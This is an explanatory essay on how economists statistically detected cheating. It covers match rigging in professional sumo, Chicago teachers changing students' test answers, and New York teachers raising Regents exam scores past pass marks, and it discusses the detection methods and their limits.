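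(*q*′ᵢ*S*′ᵢ − *F*′ᵢ) / (1 + *c*ᵢ) < *D* < (1 − *q*′ⱼ)*S*′ⱼ + *F*′ⱼ.

The left side is what the buyer gives up by losing on purpose, adjusted for the cost of raising cash. The right side is what the seller gains when an uncertain win becomes a certain one. Suppose the two men are evenly matched, an ordinary win is worth $9,000 to each, and neither worries about injury. The buyer then gives up $4,500 and the seller gains the same amount, so a trade is no better than cash. But if the buyer has to pay a go-between 20% on top of the price, each dollar off the price saves him $1.20. He will accept any discount above $3,750, and the seller will offer up to $4,500.

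Trading wins is therefore worthwhile when cash is hard to raise, when both wrestlers fear injury, or when the seller will need the win more next time. The text messages include prices, but these don't show whether wrestlers sold wins for cash or traded them, because the buyer in a trade may also pay something.

A simpler explanation for the missing reversal may be that even 11 years of tournaments were not enough to detect it. If rigging after 2000 was about 40% as common as before, the drop after a win should have shrunk from 14.5 points to about 6. The estimate of 3.0 is only a little more than one standard error below that.

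### Why the excess fell and came back

In *Corruption in Professional Sumo*, Dietl, Lang and Werner (2010) offer an explanation for the fall after 2000. They found that the eighth win brought no special jump in rank between 2000 and 2003. Excess wins fell in the same years, and both the jump and the excess wins returned after 2003.

Playing Pasts, a sports history site, reports their estimates, which are based on 33,734 observations. From January 1995 to January 2000, wrestlers on the margin won 13% more often than expected, and the winners were 10% less likely to win the next time they faced the same opponent. Both effects nearly disappeared between March 2000 and May 2003. From then until November 2006, wrestlers on the margin won 9% more often than expected, and the winners were 13% less likely to win the next match against that opponent.

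Hori and Iwamoto find this explanation "rather unconvincing" because they don't think the importance of a winning record changed much. They leave the question for later research. Their graphs of the ranking reward pool all the years from 1989 to 2012, so the graphs can't show whether the reward changed during that period. A winning record might also matter to a wrestler for reasons other than how far he moves in the rankings.

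Their data support the claim that the excess wins came back. Their estimate for the last three days is 7.7 points over the whole period from March 2000 to January 2011, but 10.3 points from March 2006 onward. This implies an average of only about 5 points before March 2006. The earlier and later periods differ by about two standard errors.

Publicity could also explain the timing. In February 2000, *Hawaii sumotori deny bout-rigging allegations* (Parker, 2000) reported that Keisuke Itai, the former wrestler whose allegations had reached the foreign press, had publicly admitted losing many of his bouts on purpose. Wrestlers may have stopped rigging bouts while people were watching and started again when the attention faded. Results for wrestlers near the bottom of the salaried ranks could help decide between the two explanations, because a losing record could still mean losing their salary,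 whatever happened to the ranking formula. If their excess wins also vanished between 2000 and 2003, publicity would be the better explanation.

Whether the eighth win lost its special value matters for the effort explanation. If it did, as Dietl and colleagues argue, the excess wins follow the incentive jump very closely, which is strong evidence that the jump causes them. But an honest wrestler would also have had less reason to make a special effort for that win, so the result can't separate rigging from effort. If the eighth win kept its value, as Hori and Iwamoto believe, honest effort should have stayed the same, and the fall in excess wins in 2000 is evidence of rigging. The same data can't support both conclusions because they depend on opposite assumptions about the eighth win's value.

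### The wrestlers whom the association punished

Hori and Iwamoto used the sanctions for a more direct test. They grouped bouts from before the scandal by whether the association later punished both wrestlers, one or neither. The table shows the excess win rate of wrestlers on the margin over the last three days, in percentage points. The figures for bouts with one or two punished wrestlers are sums of two published estimates.

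| Later punished | Mar 2000 to Jan 2011 | Mar 2006 to Jan 2011 | Mar 2009 to Jan 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither wrestler | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| One wrestler | 12.2 | 12.7 | 15.0 |
| Both wrestlers | 20.5 | 22.8 | 17.5 |

Over the full period, the gap between the top and bottom rows is 16.0 points, with a standard error of 4.4. The wrestlers whom the committee named in 2011 had been winning suspiciously often against one another for years. This is the scandal's best support for the statistical method, because the case began with phones rather than win rates. The evidence is slightly less independent if committee members also looked at match results when they had no concrete proof.

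The middle row suggests that the committee missed some corrupt wrestlers. A deal needs two willing wrestlers, and among those whom insiders named in the 1990s, the excess disappeared when a corrupt wrestler met a clean one. Here the excess is still 12.2 points when a punished wrestler met an unpunished one. Suppose that every punished wrestler was willing to make a deal and that a share *w* of the others was. The excess should then be *w* times 20.5 in mixed bouts and *w*² times 20.5 in bouts between unpunished wrestlers. The observed figures give *w* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.47, which would mean about half of the unpunished wrestlers were willing. If honest effort accounts for 3 points in every row, the second estimate of *w* falls to about 0.3. The exact share is very uncertain, but it is unlikely to be zero.

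The eighth-win test is also of little use for detecting rigging by yokozuna, or grand champions, who seldom finish near eight wins. In a follow-up, *Are yokozuna sacred?*, Hori and Iwamoto looked for other statistical signs of rigging and concluded that yokozuna had taken part too. If they are right, Gould had good reason to doubt a list of mostly second-division wrestlers.

### Why the trainees' results look so clean

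Trainees' win totals closely follow the binomial distribution, mostly because organizers tend to pair trainees who have the same record. Hori and Iwamoto, however, treat the close fit as a sign that trainees fight honestly.

If the organizers paired wrestlers with the same record in every round, half of the wrestlers with each record would win and half would lose. After seven rounds, their win totals would follow the binomial distribution exactly, no matter how hard anyone tried or how many bouts they had rigged.

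The last-round bouts in which only one trainee needed the win are better evidence. In those bouts between March 2000 and January 2011, the trainee who needed the win got it 2.0 points more often than expected, with a standard error of about 4. Averaging this with the estimate for the 1990s gives about 1 point, with a standard error of 2.8. Ordinary top-division wrestlers gained much more on day 15, 27.2 points in the 1990s and 10.9 after 2000. So a jump in rank alone doesn't make wrestlers win much more often, although a jump in income still might.

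### After May 2011

Hori and Iwamoto conclude that match rigging disappeared after the scandal "in any form that is statistically detectable". They see this as evidence of earlier rigging, since the eighth win was still worth as much and honest wrestlers had the same reason to try as before.

Only eight tournaments took place between May 2011 and July 2012, too few to support such a firm conclusion. The estimated excess for the last three days is 3.2 points, with a standard error of 3.4. This rules out a return to the 18.3 points of the 1990s but not the 7.7 points of 2000 to 2011, which is only about 1.3 standard errors away. The difference from the last five years before the scandal, when the excess was 10.3 points, is larger, at almost two standard errors.

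Hori and Iwamoto think wrestlers became more afraid of exposure, but the removal of the punished wrestlers could explain the result just as well. Before the scandal, the excess in bouts between men who escaped punishment was only about 4 to 5 points. If those men had not changed their behavior, the estimate after May 2011 would probably have been close to the one Hori and Iwamoto found.

Better concealment would also produce fewer excess wins, as Hori and Iwamoto acknowledge. For example, wrestlers who know which bouts attract suspicion could make deals earlier in the tournament, before either man is on the margin. Hori and Iwamoto also warn that rigging could return as memories fade, because the association had not changed the rewards that make it profitable.

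Kashaev and colleagues used an archive that runs from 1983 to November 2019, but the published results don't report the later years separately. Over the whole period, a wrestler who won on the margin did 6.8 points worse at the next meeting than in the two meetings before (standard error 1.0), compared with 9.4 points in the years that Duggan and Levitt studied. The reversal must therefore have been weaker on average in the other years, but the pooled figure can't show whether any of it continued after the scandal. With the archive's 52 tournaments from May 2011 onward, the standard error on the excess win rate would be about 1.3 points instead of 3.4, small enough to distinguish 7.7 points from zero.

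Anyone doing this analysis will also have to look at how the organizers pair wrestlers on the final day. The sumo fan site Tachiai uses "Darwin match" for a last-day bout between two wrestlers with seven wins each. Tachiai (2021) listed three top-division wrestlers with seven wins before the last day of the January tournament, two of whom faced each other. Tachiai (2022) counted four such bouts on the last day in November, and Tachiai (2024) counted two in March. Three tournaments are too few to show when this practice began or how common it is.

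A deal is much less attractive when both wrestlers have seven wins before their last bout. At Duggan and Levitt's figure of $33,000 for the eighth win, the buyer in an even bout would pay at most $16,500 and the seller would want at least that much, so only fear of injury leaves room for a bargain. A fixed bout also wouldn't show up in the usual evidence, because one man always finishes with eight wins and the other with seven, and the regression doesn't count either man as having more at stake. If there are more of these bouts than in the 1990s, the surplus at eight wins will shrink even if wrestlers are no more honest. The fairest comparison with the 1990s would use only bouts in which one man needed the win and the other didn't.

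## Chicago teachers who changed test answers

Duggan and Levitt could only study who won each sumo bout and when, but multiple-choice tests record every answer each student gave. A teacher who changes some of those answers is likely to disturb their pattern. Levitt and another economist, Brian Jacob, developed a way to find such disturbances in records from the Chicago public schools. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), they estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The school district also let them check their suspicions by retesting more than 100 classes under supervision.

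The study covers 1993 to 2000, when Chicago students in grades 3 to 8 took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills every May. The test had one reading section and three math sections, each with 30 to 60 questions and no penalty for guessing. Schools received the exams a week or two early. After the test, teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, so they had a legitimate reason to go through students' answers and alter the marks.

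Jacob and Levitt had every student's answers, along with earlier and later scores, for about 40,000 classes (counting each year separately). They left out eighth graders, who didn't take the test again the next year. They didn't have the paper answer sheets, so they couldn't count erasures or distinguish between teachers who changed answers, read them out during the test or rehearsed leaked questions beforehand. They call all of these "teacher cheating", whether a teacher or an administrator was responsible.

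### Gains that disappear

If a teacher raises scores by cheating, the class shows a large gain this year, but the students have learned nothing extra. Next year their gain will be unusually small, or their scores will fall. Students who had an excellent teacher should keep more of what they gained. The first indicator combines the two years:

SCORE = *g*₀² + (1 − *g*₁)²

Here *g*₀ is the class's percentile rank for this year's gain, from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest among classes in the same grade, subject and year. The second term uses *g*₁, the rank of the same students' gain a year later, whichever classes they have moved to. If a class ranks 0.98 this year and its students rank 0.05 next year, SCORE is 0.96 + 0.90 = 1.86. If the students rank 0.45 in the second year instead, SCORE is 1.26. A class in the middle both times gets 0.5. Squaring gives more weight to extreme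 ranks.

A high SCORE by itself is weak evidence of cheating, because a class that was merely lucky on test day also tends to do worse the next year.

### Suspicious answers

The table shows a hypothetical class of six students who answer five easy questions and four hard ones. A letter is a correct answer and a digit is a wrong one (1 means the student wrongly chose A, 2 means B, and so on). Before handing in the sheets, the teacher changes students 1 to 4's answers to the hard questions.

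| Student | Easy questions | Hard questions, as answered | Hard questions, as handed in | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BA2CA | 13C2 | DBCA | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 3ADC4 | 2142 | DBCA | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | B4D1A | 3413 | DBCA | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 1A3CA | D124 | DBCA | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | BADCA | 2BC3 | 2BC3 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | B2DC3 | 141A | 141A | 4 | 4 |

Jacob and Levitt measure four things about a class's answers. They start with a statistical model that estimates how likely each student was to choose A, B, C or D on each question, based on the answers of students with similar backgrounds and similar past and future scores. Including future scores protects good teachers from false suspicion, because students who really learned the material will also do well later.

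**Identical blocks.** The first measure is the probability of the least likely block of identical answers on consecutive questions. If students 1 to 4 each had a 30% chance of getting each hard question right, the probability that all four students would get all four hard questions right is 0.3¹⁶, or about one in 230 million. Jacob and Levitt repeat this calculation for every run of three to seven questions and keep the smallest result. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that students' answers are independent, which is unlikely, but Jacob and Levitt use the results only to rank classes against one another.

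**Correlated answers.** For each student and each possible answer to a question, let *e* be 1 minus the predicted probability if the student chose that answer, and 0 minus the predicted probability if not. For question *i* in a class of *n* students,

*v*ᵢ = Σⱼ (Σₛ *e*ᵢⱼₛ)² / *n*,

where the inner sum runs over students and the outer sum over the four possible answers. Suppose the model gives every answer to the first hard question a probability of 0.25. As the students answered it, *v* is 0.17. As the teacher handed it in, with four students choosing D, *v* is 1.5. The second measure is the average of *v* over all the questions.

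The third measure, **uneven correlation**, is the variance of *v* across questions. Students in an honest class may give similar answers because they had the same lessons, but a teacher who changes the answers to only some questions makes *v* very high on those and leaves it ordinary on the rest.

**Hard questions right, easy ones wrong.** The fourth measure compares each student with others who got the same total score:

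*Z* = Σᵢ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)²,

where *q*ᵢ is 1 if the student got question *i* right and 0 otherwise, and *p*ᵢ is the share of students with the same total who got it right. Students 2 and 5 both end up with seven correct answers. Suppose that 90% of students with that total get each easy question right and 62.5% get each hard one right. Student 5 then has a *Z* of 1.1, a little below the average of 1.4 for that total. Student 2, who missed two easy questions but supposedly solved every hard one, has a *Z* of 2.2. The class's measure adds up how far each student's *Z* is above or below the average.

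Jacob and Levitt rank each class from 0 to 1 on all four measures and combine the ranks in the same way as before:

ANSWERS = *m*₁² + *m*₂² + *m*₃² + *m*₄²

Jacob and Levitt's working paper *Rotten Apples* (2002) includes the answer sheets of two real classes, one suspected of cheating and one typical. In the suspected class, 15 of 23 students gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test. Three of the nine shared answers were wrong, so whoever supplied them was careless or didn't know the material. Five of the 15 students left all eight remaining questions blank. The suspected class ranked at or near the 99th percentile on all four measures, while the typical class ranked between the 17th and the 49th.

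The test scores follow the same pattern. They are in grade equivalents, so 5.8 is the national average for a fifth grader in the eighth month of the school year. The suspected class rose from 4.1 to 5.8 and then fell to 5.5, while the typical class rose from 4.2 to 5.1 and then to 6.0. Within the suspected class, only the students who shared the block of answers had a huge gain followed by a large fall.

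### Why the method needs both indicators

Cheating makes both indicators high at once, but either one can also be high in an honest class. A good teacher can produce a large gain, and a term spent on fractions can make a class's answers unusually alike. If the two indicators are unrelated among honest classes, though, very few of those classes should be extreme on both.

With a cutoff at the 95th percentile, 5% of classes are extreme on each indicator. If the indicators were independent, 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, would be extreme on both, but 1.3% are. Out of about 163,000 results (one for each class, subject and year), that is roughly 2,100 instead of 400. The excess is about 1% of all results, and chance would account for roughly a fifth of the results that are extreme on both.

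The working paper gives the general formula:

*N*(cheating) = *N*(extreme on both) − *N* × *S* × *A*,

where *N* is the number of classes and *S* and *A* are the probabilities that an honest class is extreme on SCORE and on ANSWERS. Nobody knows which classes are honest, so Jacob and Levitt estimate *S* from classes between the 50th and 75th percentiles on ANSWERS, where they expect few cheats, and estimate *A* in the corresponding way. This is their counterfactual distribution. As answers become more suspicious, the share of classes with an extreme SCORE barely changes over the lower three-quarters of the range, then rises steeply near the top.

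This counterfactual depends on the indicators being no more closely related among the most extreme honest classes than among ordinary ones. That might not be true if some teachers spend April drilling students on practice tests. Their students' scores would jump, the students would forget most of the material by the next year, and their answers would be alike because they had all memorized the same things. Jacob and Levitt found that the most highly correlated questions in suspected classes were no more likely to test the same skill than those in other classes, which is some evidence against drilling on particular topics.

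They also assigned students at random to imaginary classes and ran the algorithm on those, and it found no cheating. This shows that the formulas don't create an excess by themselves, but it can't rule out unusual teaching as the cause, because shuffling the students also removes the effects of having the same teacher.

Copying between students is a less likely explanation. A student who copies one year would probably copy the next, but being in a suspicious block one year had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with being in one the next year.

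### Four to five percent

The estimate changes with the cutoff, though not by much. The table uses the same cutoff for both indicators.

| Cutoff (percentile) | Classes cheating on a given test | Classes cheating on at least one of the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| 80th | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| 90th | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| 95th | 1.1% | 3.4% |

The last column is less than four times the middle one because many classes seem to have cheated on more than one test. A class that looked guilty on all three other tests was about 63 percentage points more likely to look guilty on the fourth. The estimated share of classes that cheated on at least one test ranges from 3.4% to 5.6%, depending on the cutoffs for the two indicators, and the headline figure of 4 to 5% comes from the middle of that range. The data include about 5,000 classes a year, so 4 to 5% is around 200 to 250 classes a year.

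Jacob and Levitt call the figure a minimum mainly because the algorithm misses a lot of cheating. It isn't designed to catch teachers who give students extra time. They also chose to exclude teachers who fill in blanks at random at the end of a test, though this seemed to be common, because a teacher could claim to have told students to mark "C" whenever they ran out of time.

The algorithm often misses classes where teachers changed answers. Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering real answer sheets. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the algorithm caught it 4% of the time. When they corrected six consecutive answers for half the class, it caught a little over half of the cases, or about a third if they scattered the changes. Test scores vary so much from year to year that a class with a poor gain often still looks ordinary after its teacher has cheated.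 When Jacob and Levitt simulated a teacher who honestly raised scores by six questions for half the class, the algorithm wrongly flagged the class only about 2% of the time.

Missed cheats also lower the estimate because some are counted among the supposedly honest classes used to calculate *S* and *A*, which makes the expected number of innocent coincidences too high.

Still, 4% isn't a strict minimum. The strictest cutoffs give 3.4%, and every figure in the table would be too high if the two indicators were more closely related among honest classes with extreme values than among ordinary ones.

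### Probation and promotion

The algorithm doesn't use information about incentives, so it could flag a class even if nothing depended on the scores. In the sumo study, by contrast, Duggan and Levitt used the value of the eighth win to decide where to look. Jacob and Levitt used incentives afterward, to check whether flags were more common where teachers had stronger incentives to cheat.

Chicago raised the stakes of its school tests in 1996, under a new schools chief, Paul Vallas. The district began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading. If a school didn't improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. Chicago also ended "social promotion", the practice of moving children up a grade regardless of what they had learned. By 1997, students in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to score at least 2.8, 5.3 and 7.0 grade equivalents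 in reading and math. Those who fell short had to attend summer school and retake the test.

Neither rule had a clear effect on classes in general. The estimated increases in cheating were 0.2 percentage points for probation and 0.1 for the promotion rule, both within the range of chance. But the effect depended strongly on how well a class had scored the year before. For a class one standard deviation (0.661 units) below average, the published coefficients imply these increases in percentage points:

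- probation: 0.19 + 0.70 × 0.661 = 0.65
- promotion rule: 0.11 + 0.49 × 0.661 = 0.43

These are large increases from a base rate of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. The paper's text swaps the two results, giving 0.43 for probation and 0.65 for promotion, which seems to be a mistake.

The Chicago Reporter, a local news outlet, described results from the same project before the final paper appeared. These early results also suggest that probation mattered more than the promotion rule, which made little difference. Cheating on the reading test jumped 75% in the spring after the first schools went on probation, but cheating in math didn't rise. Math scores had no effect on probation, so the math test serves as a placebo.

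Jacob and Levitt found other signs that cheating depended on what a teacher had to gain and how hard it was to do:

- Classes that combined two grades were 65% less likely to be flagged. Their students took different versions of the test, so a teacher couldn't copy the same answers onto every sheet.
- Third-grade teachers, the only ones allowed to test their own students, were about 50% more likely to be flagged.
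- Some students, such as those in special education or bilingual programs, took the test but didn't count in the official results. When the share of students who counted was 10 percentage points higher, cheating was about 20% more likely.
- Within flagged classes, teachers were most likely to have cheated for students who had scored between the 25th and 50th national percentiles the year before. These students were just below the national norm, so a few extra correct answers could help the school avoid probation.

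This makes it hard to dismiss the flags as noise, because noise wouldn't increase in low-scoring classes when their schools came under threat. It is weaker evidence against the effort explanation. A threatened teacher also has more reason to drill students on practice tests, and scores raised that way might fade within a year. The answer patterns are better evidence of cheating, since drilling doesn't easily explain why students would solve hard problems and miss easy ones. (Economists who studied New York's exams could instead look for cheating at the pass mark itself.)

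### The supervised retest

*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how Arne Duncan, who then ran the Chicago schools, invited the two economists in the spring of 2002 to help choose classes for the district's annual retests. Trained staff from the district's accountability office gave a different version of the test three to four weeks after the first one and guarded the answer sheets closely. The budget allowed for retesting at most 120 of almost 7,000 classes.

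Jacob and Levitt couldn't use the original algorithm unchanged for the retest because the next year's scores didn't exist yet, so they relied on the current year's gains and answers. They sorted the classes into five groups and predicted that the suspected classes would lose many points and the two control groups would lose few.

The table gives average changes in the district's standard score units. A typical student gains about 15 units a year. The district's average gains that year were 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in math. Some classes retook the test in only one subject.

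| Group | Classes | Reading gain, 2001 to 2002 | Reading change on retest | Math gain, 2001 to 2002 | Math change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, no unusual gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | not retested | not retested |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
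| Chosen at random | 24 | 14.5 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) | combined with reading | combined with reading |

The main suspects lost more than a year of reading progress in a few weeks. Without the inflated scores, their reading gain for the year was 12.6 points, slightly below the district average. The second group's real progress was about half of normal, which fits the guess that these were weak teachers who cheated to hide how little their students had learned.

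The averages don't depend on a few extreme classes. In reading, the worst loss among the high-gaining classes with ordinary answers was 7 points, and more than 80% of the main suspects lost more than that.

Students might also score lower on a retest because they don't try. The staff told students that the result wouldn't affect them, and Philip Hansen, the district's chief accountability officer, told The Chicago Reporter that students rarely do as well the second time. But this applied to every group, and the randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points.

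Luck is a more serious problem. Classes chosen for large gains will include some that had a good day, and those should do worse on a second test whether or not anyone cheated. The high-gaining classes with ordinary answers show how large this effect is, although in reading they had gained 8.2 points less than the main suspects and so should fall less on the retest. Jacob and Levitt estimate that each extra point of original gain went with an extra loss of about a quarter of a point on the retest. The difference in original reading gains would then account for only about 2 points of the nearly 17-point gap between the two groups' reading losses. In math, the two groups had gained almost the same amount, but the suspects lost 7.4 points more on the retest.

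The second group of suspects provides a further check on whether the losses only reflect good luck running out. Their original gains were close to the district average, so luck had added little, yet the group lost about 9 points in reading and 10 in math.

The retest is stronger evidence than the algorithm alone because it doesn't depend on an assumption about how honest classes behave at the extremes. It measures the same students twice within a month, once when cheating was possible and once when it wasn't. Drilling could explain a gain that disappears over a year, but students are unlikely to forget a year's worth of reading in four weeks. The retest could also have shown that the algorithm was wrong, because if it had flagged unusual but honest teachers, the suspected classes would have kept their gains, as the high-gaining control group largely did.

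The retest doesn't confirm the 4 to 5% estimate, however. Most of the retested classes were among the most suspicious in the city, and if the estimate is right, cheating would have occurred in only about one of the 24 random classes. The retest also can't show who cheated or how. Students whose teacher had rehearsed leaked questions with them would do worse on a new version of the test, just like students whose teacher had changed their answers.

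The results also showed which of the four answer measures worked best. Each figure below is the number of additional points that classes in the top 1% on that measure lost on the retest.

| Measure | Additional loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions right, easy ones wrong | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| Correlated answers | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Identical blocks | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Uneven correlation | 1.8 | 2.5 |

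The identical blocks turned out to be a fairly poor indicator of cheating, even though they stand out most on the suspected class's answer sheets. The original algorithm weighted all four measures equally, but Jacob and Levitt recommend giving more weight to the first measure in this table and little or none to the last.

### What happened to the teachers

The district investigated 29 classes whose scores had fallen by more than a grade equivalent on average. Investigators visited the schools and examined erasures on the answer sheets. The retests suggested that administrators had organized the cheating at at least two schools. There may have been more such schools, because the district had avoided retesting many classes in any one school.

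Until then, Chicago had rarely punished anyone for cheating on the test. The school board's chief attorney told The Chicago Reporter that proof usually required an eyewitness and that she could recall only two cases that had led to discipline. Jacob and Levitt report that the district used the retests to begin disciplinary action against "a number of teachers, principals, and staff", but they don't say how many or what the outcome was. In *To Catch a Cheat*, an Education Next article for general readers, they wrote that the investigations were still unfinished.

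The same article mentions a preliminary analysis of the 2003 results, which suggested that cheating had declined. Fear of being caught could explain the apparent decline, but so could more careful cheating. By 2003 anyone could read how the algorithm worked, and in the simulations, teachers who scattered their changes were harder to catch unless they changed a great many answers.

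## New York graders and the pass mark

Jacob and Levitt needed every student's answers to find cheating in Chicago, but the final scores were enough in New York's high schools. This was because the rewards there jumped at two known scores, and the teachers who graded the exams could see how close each student was to them.

New York students take the Regents Examinations at the end of courses such as algebra or U.S. history. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, including Brian Jacob of the Chicago study, examined the scores of New York City students from 2004 to 2013. They conclude that until 2010 teachers raised more than 40% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a cutoff.

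### What 55 and 65 were worth

Regents scores run from 0 to 100, and students need to pass five core exams to graduate, in English, math, science, U.S. history and global history. Students who entered high school before the fall of 2005 needed 55 on all five for a "local diploma", the lowest available, and 65 on all five for the more prestigious Regents Diploma. The state then phased out the local diploma. Most students who entered from the fall of 2008 onward needed at least 65 on every core exam to graduate.

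Schools had a stake in the same two scores. The state rated high schools partly on an index for English and math:

100 × (students at 55 or above + students at 65 or above) / all students in the cohort.

Raising a student from 64 to 65 therefore improved the school's index, while raising one from 70 to 71 did nothing.

Teachers graded the exams of students at their own school, though not necessarily their own students. They marked the multiple-choice questions with an answer key, used their judgment to score the essays and open-ended questions, and converted the total to the 100-point scale with a chart. In math and science, the state required them to rescore exams that scored between 60 and 64, and principals could order the same for scores between 50 and 54. Students didn't have the conversion charts, so they could hardly aim for exactly 65.

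Dee, Jacob and McCrary (2011), in *Manipulation in the Grading of New York's Regents Examinations*, describe a state review in which trained experts rescored a random selection of exams from June 2005. They gave 80% of the exams a lower score than the local teachers had. This shows that the teachers graded generously, but not that the pass mark influenced them. The counts around the pass mark of 65 are better evidence of that influence. In June 2009, 395 students across the state scored 64 in U.S. history and 6,412 scored 65. Farther up the scale, 3,957 students scored 76 and 3,987 scored 77.

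### Fitting a curve across the gap

To estimate how many scores teachers raised, Dee and colleagues set aside the scores near each cutoff and fitted a smooth curve to the rest, which nobody had a reason to change. They used the curve to estimate how common each score near the cutoff would have been if teachers hadn't raised any.

The researchers used the grading rules to choose which scores to set aside. For the cutoff at 65, the suspicious range starts at 60, because the rescoring rule also started there. In math and science the range normally ends at 65, since a teacher can usually award enough partial credit to land exactly on the pass mark. In English, one more point on an essay typically adds four points to the final score, turning a 63 into a 67, so the range extends to 67 or a little higher.

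The curve comes from this regression, where *F*ₛ is the number of exams with score *s*:

*F*ₛ = *π*₀ + *π*₁*s* + *π*₂*s*² + … + *π*₆*s*⁶ + Σⱼ *λ*ⱼ 1[*s* = *j*] + *ε*ₛ

The powers of *s* form the smooth curve. The term 1[*s* = *j*] equals 1 for the suspicious score *j* and 0 for every other score, so each suspicious score gets its own constant *λ*. That constant measures the gap between the actual count and the curve, and it keeps the suspicious score from affecting the curve's shape.

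Suppose 4,000 students take a math exam with a single pass mark of 65. The curve fitted to the other scores gives 96 students at a score of 59 and 124 at 66. It is nearly straight over this short range, rising by about four students per point.

| Score | Actual students | Fitted curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 | 100 | −46 |
| 61 | 55 | 104 | −49 |
| 62 | 61 | 108 | −47 |
| 63 | 63 | 112 | −49 |
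| 64 | 67 | 116 | −49 |
| 65 | 356 | 120 | +236 |
| 66 | 125 | 124 | +1 |
| 67 | 127 | 128 | −1 |
| 68 | 134 | 132 | +2 |
| 69 | 135 | 136 | −1 |

The missing mass is 240 students and the excess mass is 236. Both estimate the number of raised scores with some error, so the method averages them to get 238, or 6% of all the exams. The curve predicts 540 students between 60 and 64, so teachers raised about 44% of the near misses.

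The method assumes that the true distribution is smooth, that the curve is flexible enough to follow it, and that teachers did not move scores into or out of the range from elsewhere. The last assumption is partly testable, because raising a score across the cutoff removes it from below and adds it above, so the two amounts should match. In the data, the shortfall below the cutoff was similar in size to the excess above it. When Dee and colleagues widened the range by a point on either side, they found no significant anomaly at the added scores.

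On the June 2004 biology exam, 1,820 students scored 77, about twice as many as scored 76 or 78. This spike came from the score conversion rather than cheating, since two different raw totals converted to 77 and only one converted to each of its neighbors. The economists corrected for this by dividing the number of students at each score by the number of raw totals that converted to it.

The estimate covers only the extra generosity near a cutoff. If a school's teachers had added three points to every exam, the whole distribution would have shifted but stayed smooth, and the method would not have detected the added points.

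### The density test

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, developed a test for a simpler question, whether the distribution jumps at the cutoff. Economists often compare people just above a cutoff with people just below it, assuming that luck separated them. The comparison is invalid if people can choose their side, and a jump in the distribution suggests that they did.

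1. Draw a histogram with very narrow bars, none of which straddles the cutoff.
2. On each side separately, fit a straight line to the heights of the bars. A bar at distance *d* from the cutoff gets a weight of 1 − *d*/*h*, and bars farther away than *h* get none.
3. Extend both lines to the cutoff. Call their heights there *f*₋ on the left and *f*₊ on the right.
4. Calculate the jump, *θ* = ln *f*₊ − ln *f*₋, and divide it by its standard error.

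For *n* observations, the standard error is approximately

√[ (1/*nh*) × (24/5) × (1/*f*₊ + 1/*f*₋) ].

A small *h* keeps the lines close to the cutoff but uses fewer observations, so the standard error grows.

McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote. In popular elections to the U.S. House of Representatives, the Democratic candidate's margin showed no significant jump at zero (*θ* = −0.06, standard error 0.11). In 35,052 votes by House members on bills and motions, the jump at 50% was 0.52 (standard error 0.08), so the distribution was about 1.7 times as high just above 50% as just below it. This jump can arise without cheating, because members can trade votes and their leaders can hold back a bill they expect to lose.

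The test assumes that the distribution would be continuous without manipulation and that manipulation runs in one direction. McCrary imagines teachers whose grades decide who goes to summer school. They fail some students who would benefit from summer school and pass an equal number who would be harmed by it. The teachers manipulate scores on a large scale, but the test detects nothing because the two groups cancel out.

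Failing to find a jump is weak evidence of honesty for another reason. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 manipulation tests on data from 36 published studies. In more than 44% of the tests, the data couldn't rule out an upward jump of 50% at the cutoff.

Exam scores pose a further problem because they are whole numbers. *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design When the Running Variable Is Discrete* (2016) proposes a test designed for such data, on which the conventional tests can perform poorly. This may be because, as in the table above, the whole spike is at 65, so a line fitted to scores from 65 up would average it with its ordinary neighbors and understate the jump. For the Regents exams, Dee, Jacob and McCrary instead compared the jump from 64 to 65 with the differences between other adjacent scores and found that it was far larger.

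The excess-mass method is reliable only if its curve is accurate across six or more missing scores, while the density test's lines have to be accurate only near the cutoff. But the excess-mass method estimates how many scores teachers raised, which the size of a jump can't show.

### How many scores, and whose

The main sample contains 1,629,910 core exams that 514,632 New York City students took between the 2003–04 and 2009–10 school years. It includes only each student's first attempt at a subject, because students who fail tend to retake the exam more often than those who pass, which could create a cluster of scores above the pass mark even if teachers didn't manipulate any.

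Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers raised 5.7% of all these exams over one of the two cutoffs, and 43.9% of those in the range where a small change would be enough. The paper isn't entirely clear about the denominator of the second figure. In a note to the main graph, it covers expected scores below the cutoff, but in the formula in the text it also includes the cutoff itself. In the invented example, including the cutoff would lower the result from 44% to 36%. If the published figure uses the larger denominator, teachers raised more than 43.9% of the exams expected to fall just below the cutoff.

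The practice extended beyond New York City. Dee, Jacob and McCrary estimate that 3 to 5% of passing scores across the state in the June 2009 exams should have been below 65, and that the rate in the city was about twice as high.

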